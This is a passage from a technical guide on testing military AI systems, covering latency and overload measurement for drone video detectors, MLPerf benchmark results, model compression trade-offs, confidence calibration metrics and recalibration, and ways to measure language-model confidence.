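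Once testers have found the highest acceptable load, they hold it for as long as a mission lasts. Processors slow down when they get hot. If the drone's computer takes 110 ms a frame after 90 minutes at 45°C, it can process only nine of the ten frames that arrive each second, and a ten-minute test would have missed this. A short test would also miss the unreleased memory mentioned under endurance testing, which at one megabyte a second would fill eight gigabytes in a little over two hours.

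Testers also need to time the whole path from sensor to display. In the drone's case, the camera might take 33 ms, resizing the frame 12, the model 70, compressing the video 60, the radio link 200 and the analyst's screen 50, for a total of 425 ms. Doubling the model's speed would cut that total by only 8 percent. Adding up the stages' 99th percentiles gives a poor estimate of the total's 99th percentile, because the stages may not all be slow on the same frame. Testers can measure the total directly by pointing the drone's camera at a running clock and photographing the clock next to the analyst's screen. The delay is the difference between the two times in the photograph.

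### Overload

Suppose a ground station receives four video feeds of 30 frames a second and runs a model that can process 100 frames a second. Because 120 frames arrive each second, the queue grows by 20 frames a second. After a minute 1,200 frames are waiting, and a new frame has to wait 1,200 ÷ 100 = 12 seconds. A truck moving at 54 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres in that time, so the position in the analyst's alert is 180 metres out of date. After ten minutes the delay is two minutes, unless the computer has already run out of memory. Uncompressed high-definition frames take up about six megabytes each, so the first minute's queue alone fills more than seven gigabytes.

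The software can drop the surplus frames instead. The model then processes 100 of every 120 frames, and if it has 90 percent recall on those, its recall over all frames is 0.90 × 100 ÷ 120 = 75 percent. A supplier who leaves the dropped frames out of the calculation can still report 90 percent, so testers should count every frame the cameras send.

How much this harms the mission depends on which frames the software drops. If it drops every sixth frame, a truck that is in view for two seconds still appears in 50 processed frames, and the model will probably find it. If it drops all the surplus frames from one feed, that feed falls from 30 frames a second to ten. Software that keeps a full queue of 100 frames and rejects new frames is worse than either, because it delays every frame it accepts by a second. For live video, a very short queue that discards the oldest frame is usually best.

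### Speed measures for language models

A language model processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. MLCommons divides the work in the same way. Time to first token covers the prompt, and time per output token covers the rest of the answer. The total for an answer of n tokens is roughly

time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

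If the first token takes two seconds and each later token takes 15 ms, a 1,250-token answer takes about 21 seconds. If those times are three seconds and 80 ms, the same answer takes about 103 seconds. The slower rate is 12.5 tokens a second, or roughly nine English words, which is still faster than most people read. It may be fine for an analyst who starts reading at once, but not for software that needs the complete answer before it can act. Testing models that write out their reasoning before answering also requires measuring the time until the useful part of the answer begins.

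Measuring throughput in tokens per second accounts for differences in answer length, but suppliers can mean either the total for all users or the speed each user gets. A server that produces 100,000 tokens a second for 5,000 users gives each of them 20. In March 2026, MLCommons released a demonstration of MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that plots total throughput against speed per user, so buyers can see how one falls as the other rises.

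Measured latency also depends on where the clock starts. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a working draft from the internet standards body, explains that time to first token includes the network, gateway and firewall when measured at the user's computer, but only the queue and prompt processing when measured at the model's software. Another draft, IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), lists the treatment of failed and truncated responses as an open issue. This matters because, as with dropped frames, a server that abandons its slowest requests will have excellent latency on the rest.

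Agents spend part of their time waiting for other software. If an agent takes 40 seconds to finish a task and its tools account for 30 of them, a model twice as fast saves only five seconds. The latest benchmark for personal computers, described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Client v2.0 Expands AI PC Benchmarking with Image Generation* (2026), therefore reports model time and tool time separately. The chance of a delay also rises with the number of calls an agent makes to the model. If 1 percent of calls are slow, an agent that makes 20 independent calls has an 18 percent chance of at least one slow call.

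### MLPerf and its published figures

MLPerf Inference uses a program, LoadGen, to send inputs to a system in one of four patterns called scenarios. The military examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Scenario | How inputs arrive | Main result | Similar military task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Stream | The next input follows each answer | 90th percentile latency | One drone camera |
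| Multi-Stream | The same, for several channels | Number of streams the system can support | Several feeds at a ground station |
| Server | At random | Throughput within a latency limit | Questions from many analysts |
| Offline | All at the start | Peak throughput | Overnight search of stored video |

The 90th percentile in the first row, which comes from MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, is more lenient than the 99th percentile in the drone's requirement. In the first two scenarios, LoadGen also waits for each answer before sending the next query, whereas a real camera keeps sending frames, so neither scenario can reproduce the overload at the ground station. The runs are also too short to reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear. MLCommons (2026) sets the Single-Stream test of its object detector at 1,024 queries and 60 seconds, and the Multi-Stream test at 270,336 queries or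 600 seconds.

The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026, according to *Posts by Neha Mathews* on chipmaker AMD's website. One of its tests uses GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model that joined the benchmark in April with version 6.0. MLCommons (2026) specified the test in detail for that version.

| Condition | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 99th percentile | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
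| Time per output token | 80 ms | 15 ms |
| Average input | 5,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| Average output | 1,250 tokens | 1,250 tokens |

The system must also reach set scores in mathematics, science and coding, because a vendor could otherwise gain speed by making the model worse. The speed test uses easier tasks than the accuracy test, so MLCommons repeats the science questions with the system in its speed setting. It also requires average answer length to stay within 10 percent of the reference, which stops a vendor from gaining speed by shortening answers.

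These conditions have a large effect on the results. StorageReview reports NVIDIA's version 6.0 figures for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on a system of 288 processors. The system produced 2,494,310 tokens a second in the Offline scenario and 1,555,110 in the Server scenario, so random arrivals and latency limits reduced throughput by 38 percent. A buyer who used the Offline figure to plan a system for answering analysts' questions would order far too little hardware.

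NVIDIA's table for the same round also lists GPT-OSS 120B, at 1,046,150 tokens a second in the Offline scenario and 1,096,770 in the Server scenario. The Server scenario's latency limit shouldn't make a machine faster, and the table combines several entries, so the two figures probably come from different setups. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios, so their claims are only partly comparable.

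Throughput comparisons need power figures, even when a single vendor is comparing its own old and new hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports NVIDIA's claim that its new Vera Rubin hardware is 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the previous generation, but at 2,300 watts instead of 1,400. If both use their full power, the new hardware is 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast per watt. A command vehicle with a small generator might not be able to handle the extra power and heat, even if a data centre could.

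A good result file records both the speed of a run and whether it met the test conditions. In AMD's sample run of the language model Llama 2 70B, the software reported 100,282 tokens and 354 completed answers per second, and confirmed that the run met the latency limits, the minimum duration and the minimum number of queries. Testers of a military model could use the same format and add the temperature, power limit and number of dropped inputs.

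### Fielded hardware and poor networks

The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to measure response time, but it doesn't require them to use the planned operational hardware. They may also test the integrated model in simulated environments. A simulation can show whether alerts reach the right screen, but to test heat and power limits, testers need the real computer in its sealed case, running the radio and the video software alongside the model.

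MLPerf has begun to test agents on small computers. Daws (2026), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*, reports that the Jetson Thor, a small NVIDIA computer, cut the running time of a series of agent tasks by a factor of 6.4. Buyers should treat this as a vendor's figure and ask whether the baseline was older hardware or older software on the same hardware, because the difference matters to a unit that already owns the computer.

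When the model runs on a remote computer, sending data over the network may take longer than running the model. A two-megabyte image takes 16 seconds to send over a link of one megabit a second, while a text answer of 1,250 tokens takes about 0.04 seconds. Testers can reproduce poor links in a laboratory with software that delays data, limits the rate and discards some packets. They should vary the delay, rate and packet loss one at a time and then together, and repeat a few runs over the actual radio.

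Testers should also cut the link between the drone and the ground computer completely and see how the system recovers. Suppose the computer receives 10 frames a second and can process 13. After a 30-second break, the drone sends the 300 frames it has stored, along with the live video. The computer has spare capacity for only three stored frames a second, so it takes 100 seconds to catch up. If the analyst needs current alerts, the software should process the live frames first and then the stored ones.

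### Compressing the model

Developers often have to compress a model to fit it on a small computer. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, and pruning removes parameters or whole layers. Both reduce how much data the processor has to fetch from memory, and many processors also calculate faster with shorter numbers.

When a language model serves one user, memory speed is often the main limit on throughput, because the computer typically has to read all the model's parameters for every token. Eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second can therefore produce at most about six tokens a second at 16 bits and 25 at 4 bits. The real gain will be smaller if the processor spends time converting the 4-bit numbers back to 16 bits.

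Quantizing a model or removing layers to increase throughput may reduce its accuracy. *Posts by Fulu Li* describes work at AMD in September 2025 that quantized Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, and removed some of its 126 layers. According to AMD, this increased throughput, and further training kept accuracy high on the MLPerf tasks. That training could help more on the benchmark than on other work, so a military buyer would want to see results on its own documents.

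For object detection, MLPerf limits how much accuracy a vendor may give up. In version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) added YOLO11 Large, a detector for small devices. The detector's reference score is a mean average precision of 53.4 percent on everyday photographs. A vendor's entry must reach either 99 percent of that score (52.9) or 95 percent (50.7), which leaves room for aggressive quantization.

The other way to gain speed is to use a smaller model, which can lose much more accuracy than compression. The nano version of YOLO11 has about a tenth of the parameters of the large version and scores 39.5. The extra-large version has more than twice as many parameters as the large one but scores only 1.3 points higher. A programme that needs a faster detector should therefore compare a compressed large model with an uncompressed small one on the same computer.

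A limit on the average loss of recall may not prevent a large loss on the vehicles that matter. Suppose a detector finds 828 of 900 large vehicles and 72 of 100 small ones, for an overall recall of 90 percent. After compression, it finds the same 828 large vehicles but only 45 small ones. Its overall recall is 87.3 percent, which is 97 percent of the original and above the programme's threshold of 85 percent, but it now misses more than half of the small vehicles. Testers should therefore report recall on small vehicles separately when they retest a compressed model.

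Compression can still be worthwhile when the uncompressed model is too slow. At the ground station with four feeds, the original model dropped a sixth of the frames, so its recall was 90 percent on the frames it processed but 75 percent on all frames. If a compressed version has 87 percent recall and can process 130 frames a second, it drops none of the 120 that arrive each second, so its recall on all frames is also 87 percent.

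## How to test confidence calibration

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that was about 90 percent confident but right only about 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the U.S. Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, discussed the program in 2021. It first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. Its accuracy fell sharply when it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

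Little else about the test is public. The report doesn't give the test's date, the number of images or the rule for scoring answers. It had appeared by 13 December 2021, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021) linked to it. The number of images hardly matters, because even if the program got five right out of only 20, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy would run from 11 to 47 percent, far below 90 percent.

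The accuracy figure could depend heavily on how answers were scored. Suppose each image showed eight missiles and an answer counted as right only if the program found all of them. A program that found 84 percent of missiles, and whose misses were independent, would be right on 0.84⁸ = 25 percent of images. A confidence score of 0.90 for each missile would then be only six percentage points too high. Simpson mentioned no such rule, but the example shows why testers must settle what a score refers to before they compare it with accuracy. A 2026 Military Times article also changed the account by attributing the 25 percent to "real conditions", while the original describes only a new sensor and viewing angle.

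A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 80 percent of the boxes that the drone's detector scores at 0.80 should contain vehicles. Testing this requires many boxes, because one in five at that score should be wrong even if the detector is calibrated. Turri and colleagues argue that confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, and that developers must validate them before deployment.

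### From scores to a reliability diagram

Testers run the detector on footage withheld from the developer and match its boxes to vehicles, as in the performance test. They record each box's confidence score and whether the box was correct. They should use only one box each time a vehicle passes through the picture, because 300 boxes on the same truck give little more information than one. They then group boxes with similar scores. Suppose 1,000 boxes fall into three groups.

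| Average score | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 80 percent | 76.3 to 83.3 percent |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 70 percent | 64.6 to 74.9 percent |
| 0.55 | 200 | 120 | 60 percent | 53.1 to 66.5 percent |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each group against the group's average score. ("Reliability" here means calibration.) A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.75 lie below it, so the model is overconfident at those scores, and the point for 0.55 lies above it, so the model is underconfident there. The intervals show that chance could easily explain the gap at 0.55, that the gap at 0.75 is borderline, and that the gap at 0.95 is certainly real. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises plotting each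 point at the group's average score rather than at the middle of its range, which can mislead if the scores are bunched at one end.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (boxes in group ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

For the three groups this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The programme's limit is 5 percentage points, so the detector fails.

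The ratio of expected to observed correct boxes, another measure that Lane reviews, shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall, which ECE does not. If the scores were right, 0.95 × 500 + 0.75 × 300 + 0.55 × 200 = 810 of the 1,000 boxes should be correct. Only 730 were, so the ratio is 1.11. A ratio above 1 means that the model is overconfident overall.

Testers can calculate the Brier score without grouping the boxes. They square the difference between each box's confidence score and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), then average the results. A lower Brier score is better. In the 0.95 group, a correct box adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. The other groups average 0.2125 and 0.2425, and the weighted total is 0.2035. Contracts should specify the formula, because the original version of the Brier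 score adds the errors for both outcomes, "vehicle" and "no vehicle", which gives 0.407 for the same detector.

### Why a low ECE is not enough

A developer could bring the ECE to zero by replacing every box's score with 0.73, the detector's overall accuracy. All 1,000 boxes would then form one group with an average score of 0.73 and 73 percent correct. But an analyst with time to check only 500 boxes could no longer use the scores to decide which to check first. It is better to replace each score with the accuracy of its group, so that 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 becomes 0.60.

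| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Vehicles in the 500 highest-scored boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.2035 | 400 |
| Always 0.73 | 0 | 0.1971 | 365 on average, if the analyst picks at random |
| Accuracy of each group | 0 | 0.1910 | 400 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score can distinguish between the two repairs, but it also ranks the constant score of 0.73 above the original scores, even though the original scores are more useful to the analyst.

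The reason becomes clear when the Brier score is split into three parts, which Lane calls reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table of groups, here 0.0125. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and these differences make ranking possible. Accuracies of 80, 70 and 60 percent around an average of 73 give a resolution of 0.0061. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of boxes that are correct, and is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971. The original score is therefore 0.0125 − 0.0061 + 0.1971 = 0.2035. A constant score of 0.73 removes both the reliability and resolution terms, which improves the detector's result because poor calibration added more to the total than resolution subtracted. Replacing each score with its group's accuracy removes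 only the reliability term.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different test sets hard to compare. On easy footage where 95 percent of boxes are correct, a model that gives every box a confidence score of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than any in the table, even though it cannot rank the boxes. Lane points out that the split works only when several outputs share a score. Most models produce scores with many decimals, so testers have to group them first.

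Developers often report a third measure, log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A wrong box adds 3.0 at a score of 0.95 and 9.2 at 0.9999, while its Brier score never exceeds 1. Log loss exposes extreme overconfidence well, but one annotator's error can distort it. If the annotator overlooked a truck that the model scored at 0.9999, the correct box is counted as wrong and adds about as much as three real errors at 0.95.

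### Group boundaries and sample size

If testers had put the boxes scored 0.75 and 0.55 in one group, the group's average score would have been 0.67 and its accuracy 66 percent. Overconfidence in one set of boxes would have nearly canceled underconfidence in the other, and the ECE would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.08 without any change to the model.

Cancellation inside a wide group can hide much worse faults. Suppose a group runs from 0.70 to 0.90 and contains 100 boxes at 0.72, of which 88 are correct, and 100 at 0.88, of which 72 are correct. The average score is 0.80 and the accuracy is 80 percent, so the gap is zero, although every score is wrong by 16 points and the lower-scored boxes are more often correct. Narrow groups would reveal this, but they contain fewer boxes, so chance affects each group more. The ECE can also jump when a box's score crosses a boundary, for example by changing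 from 0.899 to 0.901. Testers should fix the boundaries before the test and report the ECE for one or two other groupings to show how much it depends on the boundaries. Lane describes alternatives that avoid boundaries by fitting a smooth curve or by adding up the errors in order of score.

Small samples make ECE too high on average. By chance, some groups fall above the diagonal and others below it, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. For example, if a perfectly calibrated detector's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and divided into ten groups of equal width, its ECE will average about 7 points with 200 independent boxes, or 20 per group. It will therefore usually fail the programme's 5-point limit. With 2,000 boxes, the average falls to about 2 points.

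Testers can simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. They keep the model's scores, randomly mark each box as correct with a probability equal to its score, and calculate the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of values to expect. For the 1,000 boxes in the example, the average would be about 1.5 points, so an observed ECE of 10 points is far outside the range. Lane describes a more general form of this method as consistency resampling. To estimate the uncertainty in the observed ECE, testers can resample the real boxes with replacement, preferably a whole clip at a time.

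A limit on the size of the gap, with a minimum number of boxes, is a better pass mark than using the simulation to accept any model that is not significantly different from a calibrated one. Under the simulation rule, a small test would pass almost any model, because hardly any differences are significant with so little data. Lane notes that a very large test would fail every real model, since none is perfectly calibrated and enough data will always show it.

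### Recalibration

Recalibration converts a model's confidence scores into better-calibrated ones after training. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular. Of the methods the paper compared, temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest, and often the most effective.

To apply temperature scaling to a single yes-or-no score p, the developer calculates the logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), divides it by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, a score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing that by a T of 2 gives 1.47, which converts to a new score of 0.81. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. With several classes, the developer divides the model's raw output for each class by T before converting the outputs into probabilities.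 In either case, the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples.

For the 1,000 boxes, the best temperature is very close to 2. Platt scaling, a common extension that multiplies the logit by one number (here 0.36) and adds another (0.33), fits the three groups better.

| Original score | Share correct | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
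| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ECE | | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Temperature scaling brings the detector inside the 5-point limit mainly by correcting the largest group. It makes the other two groups worse, because a single temperature can't lower the score of 0.95 while raising the score of 0.55. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, can fit almost any pattern in which a higher original score never gets a lower new score. They need more data, because with few examples they also fit random noise in the sample. Even temperature scaling, the simplest method, is still a subject of basic research, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) is about its elementary properties.

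Changing the temperature does not change the order of the boxes in this example, so the detector is no better at telling trucks from sheds. But it can change which boxes the analyst sees. If the alert threshold stays at 0.70, the boxes that scored 0.75 now score 0.63, and the analyst no longer sees them or the 210 vehicles in them. Whoever recalibrates the scores must convert the threshold in the same way, and testers should check that the number of alerts has not changed.

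Temperature scaling cannot correct every calibration fault. If the Air Force program's 0.90 was a yes-or-no score, no temperature above zero could have lowered it to 0.25, because the method never moves such a score across 0.5.

The data used to choose the temperature must be separate from the test data. Overfitting is most extreme when developers instead replace each score with its group's accuracy. If they calculate those accuracies on the test set and then measure ECE on the same set, the result will always be zero. For example, if a group's true accuracy is 80 percent but 17 of its 20 test boxes happen to be correct, the new score is 0.85 and the measured gap is zero, but the score will be five points too high in service. A temperature is a single number, so it overfits much less, but fitting it on the test set can still make calibration look better than it is. Training data are also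 unsuitable, because the model may be right on 99 percent of the examples it learned from, and a temperature fitted to them would not lower its high scores.

The Department of Defense manual divides data into four sets. Recalibration fits best with the validation set, whose stated purpose includes tuning a model's settings. Testers then measure the recalibrated model on the independent set.

### Classes and conditions

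A detector can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in important conditions. Suppose 1,000 boxes all have a score of 0.80. Of these, 800 come from desert footage and 86 percent are correct, while 200 come from snow and 56 percent are correct. In total, 688 + 112 = 800 boxes are correct, which matches the score of 0.80, but in snow the scores are 24 points too high. Testers should therefore draw a separate diagram for each important condition, with enough boxes in each to distinguish a real gap from chance. Lane also describes a grouping diagram, which splits the inputs in each score group into two sets whose accuracies differ as much as possible. It can reveal weaknesses in conditions that nobody thought to list, but it requires access to the features of the inputs.

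Box size is one such condition for detectors. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) argues that box size biases confidence scores, and that this bias harms detection performance as well as calibration. In an invented example, a detector scores 100 large boxes at 0.60, of which 80 are correct, and 100 small boxes at 0.70, of which 50 are correct. An analyst who checks the 100 highest-scored boxes sees only the small ones and finds 50 vehicles. If the developer recalibrates each size separately, the large boxes move to 0.80 and the small ones to 0.50, and the analyst finds 80 vehicles by checking the same number of boxes. Recalibrating all the boxes with a single temperature could not achieve this, because the small boxes would still rank above the large ones.

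Developers can also correct each class separately. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant of temperature scaling with one temperature per class, but a rare class may have too few examples to fit its temperature well. For example, a temperature for rocket launchers based on 15 boxes could be worse than the general one.

Lane describes three things that "calibrated" can mean for a model that chooses among several classes. The weakest and most common version checks only the score of the class that the model chose. Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities for each class separately, including classes that the model did not choose. The strictest version requires the whole set of probabilities to be right together. The differences matter when an unlikely mistake would be disastrous. Two models may both label a vehicle "army truck" at 0.70,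 while one gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.25. A test of the top score alone would not distinguish between them, but a commander would want to know that the second model gave a 25 percent chance that the vehicle was an ambulance.

### Vehicles that get no score

Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier, because a classifier scores every image but a detector gives no score to a vehicle it misses. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) concludes that testers who see only a detector's outputs cannot calibrate its scores against recall, and calibrates them against precision instead. A score of 0.80 then means that 80 percent of the boxes with that score are correct, but it does not show how many vehicles the detector missed.

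Whether a detection counts as correct depends on how much the predicted box must overlap a real object. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.80, and 80 of them overlap a real vehicle by at least 0.5. With 0.5 as the minimum overlap, the detector is calibrated at that score. With a minimum of 0.3, 90 boxes might count as correct, which would make the detector underconfident by 10 points. With a minimum of 0.7, only 60 might count, which would make it overconfident by 20 points. A report should therefore state the minimum overlap next to the ECE.

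*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) describes calibration measured only on the boxes a detector returns as a weaker, incomplete form of the problem. But including the objects it missed is not simple. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022), which compared 3D object detectors, found that its Brier scores were very sensitive to which items it counted. The worked example would show the same effect if its 1,000 boxes came from footage with 830 vehicles, of which the detector found 730 and missed 100.

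| Items counted | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 boxes | 0.204 |
| The boxes, plus 100 missed vehicles with a score of 0 | 0.276 |
| Only the 830 real vehicles, found or missed | 0.167 |
| The 1,000 boxes, plus 9,000 boxes on empty ground with a score of 0.01 | 0.020 |

The last row shows that a detector can get an excellent score by drawing thousands of low-confidence boxes on empty desert, because it is right that they contain nothing. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* rejects this way of scoring and counts only the real vehicles, as in the third row. But this leaves out all 270 false alarms, which cause much of the harm from an overconfident detector. For the drone, it is clearer to measure calibration on the boxes that the analyst would see and to report recall beside it. Without the recall figure, a developer could improve the calibration figure by suppressing every difficult box,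 which would remove the vehicles in those boxes from the test.

### When the inputs change

Everything so far assumes that the model will receive inputs like those in the test. Simpson's example suggests that a lot depends on this assumption, because the program might well have passed a calibration test on images from the first sensor.

A 2017 study reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a 2019 comparison of methods found both accuracy and calibration deteriorate when the inputs change. The 2021 paper's own findings were more favourable to newer models. According to Lane's summary, a model's structure matters more to calibration than its size, and some recent designs were among the best calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions (an older way of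 processing images in small patches). Testers therefore cannot assume that a modern network is overconfident and have to measure the calibration of each model.

Many early experiments used artificial changes to images, such as added blur or noise. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on images from new places, populations or equipment, such as photos from wildlife cameras in new locations, and X-rays and breast scans from other scanners. They combined five ways of training with ten ways of recalibrating, and measured both ECE and Brier score.

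Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary examples, improved calibration on the changed inputs for all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method designed for changed inputs. But on several tasks it made calibration worse on familiar inputs.

Suppose, for example, that boxes scored at 0.80 are correct 80 percent of the time in the desert and 60 percent in snow. If recalibration lowers their score to 0.70, the error in snow shrinks from 20 points to 10, but a new error of 10 points appears in the desert. The unrelated pictures probably work similarly, by lowering the model's confidence in everything. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the flying will be over snow. Correcting the scores in both places requires a way to detect which terrain is in the image, which is the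 subject of competence testing.

Other measures had fewer drawbacks. Models adapted from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated on changed inputs than models trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, were also better calibrated on changed inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues used three models at a time and got the best results on changed inputs by recalibrating each model before averaging, though recalibrating after averaging tended to work better on familiar inputs. Using the texture photographs often made the calibration of ensembles worse. An ensemble of three also needs roughly three times the computing, which the drone's computer may not be able to handle at ten frames a second.

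These results give a military programme a good list of things to try, but it can't assume the figures will apply to its own system. The study covered classification of whole images, mostly everyday photographs and medical scans, and included no subjects trying to avoid detection. Testers can measure the same effect directly for the drone by freezing the temperature chosen on familiar footage, running the detector on the unfamiliar part of the independent test set, and reporting the ECEs for familiar and unfamiliar footage side by side. If the ECE were 0.03 on familiar footage and 0.22 on unfamiliar footage, the commander should not rely on the scores in a new region until someone has checked them there.

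After fielding, a unit can also use calibrated scores to estimate precision without labels. If a week's alerts have an average score of 0.73, about 73 percent should be correct. An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine in August 2023 recommended building such measures into deployed defence systems, and added that calibrated scores would help users who move between systems. But the estimate fails when it would be most valuable. For example, on the images from the second sensor, it would have put the Air Force program's accuracy at 90 percent. A unit therefore still has to label a sample regularly and compare it with the scores.

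### Choosing when to act

The strongest practical reason to want true probabilities is that they show when an action is worth its cost. Suppose the drone's software must decide whether to refer an image to an analyst. If it refers an empty image, it wastes some of her time, and that counts as a cost of 1. If it fails to refer an image that contains a vehicle, the cost is 9. When the probability of a vehicle is p, holding the image back has an expected cost of 9p, and referring it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 0.10, so the software should refer every image with a probability of 10 percent or more. In general,

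threshold = cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a miss)

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model gives 1,000 images a 0.05 probability of containing a vehicle, and the software holds them all back. If 5 percent do contain vehicles, the 50 misses cost 450, while referring every image would have cost 950. If 20 percent do, the score is miscalibrated and the rule picks the more expensive option, because the 200 misses cost 1,800 and referring every image would have cost only 800.

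An overall ECE may not reveal this. The worked example included only boxes scored above 0.5, so its ECE does not measure calibration near 0.10, where the decision is made. Testers have to lower the software's threshold, record the low-scoring boxes it would normally discard, and check calibration in that range. If 40 of 400 independent boxes scored at 0.10 contain vehicles, the 95 percent interval for the true proportion is 7.4 to 13.3 percent. That is precise enough, because the cost ratio is itself a rough judgement.

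A threshold of 0.10 also has to fit the time available for checking. At that score, the analyst checks ten images for every vehicle she finds, and she has time to check only 60 alerts an hour. If the threshold produces 200 an hour, the programme can assign more analysts or send her the 60 with the highest scores. In the second case, the ranking matters more than the exact probabilities.

The threshold should be high when a false label does more harm than a missed one. If wrongly labelling a vehicle as hostile is 99 times as harmful as failing to label a hostile one, the software should apply the label only at a probability of 0.99 or more. The Air Force program's 0.90 would not have been enough. But a score of 0.99 is harder to verify. The failure-free test described under reliability needs 299 independent labels without an error to support that figure at 95 percent confidence, and a test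 set with a few hundred hostile vehicles may not yield that many.

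## How to test the stated confidence of language models

A detector attaches one score to each box, but a language model calculates a probability for each token it writes rather than one score for the whole answer. These probabilities are for particular words, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose an officer asks where a convoy stopped, and the model gives "at the bridge" a probability of 0.45, "by the bridge" 0.40 and "at the ford" 0.15. The answer that the convoy stopped at the bridge has a total probability of 0.85, but neither wording of it has more than 0.45.

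Testers can get a confidence figure from three sources.

| Source | What testers need | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens | Software that reports them, which the supplier of a remote model may not offer | The figure depends on wording and length |
| A percentage the model states when asked | Only the ability to send it text | Nearly every answer gets a figure close to 100 |
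| Agreement among repeated answers | Several runs of each question, and a way to tell which answers mean the same | The model may repeat the same mistake |

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a 20-token answer has a probability of only 0.36 even if every token has a probability of 0.95. Taking the geometric mean removes the effect of length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a digit in a grid reference has 0.30, the mean is still 0.93. Another method, called P(True), shows the model its finished answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token for "yes".

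Stated percentages are the easiest confidence measure to collect, but small models rarely vary them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Testers with access to token probabilities can get a finer figure by averaging the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the first digit after "0.", counting a 9 as 0.95 and a 6 as 0.65. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.83.

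Agreement between repeated answers works well as a measure of confidence when a model guesses at random. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. But when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, both of which are wrong. At least five of those answers must have matched, so agreement would have given a wrong answer a confidence of at least 50 percent. Comparing answers from several models can help, because different models often make different mistakes (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025).

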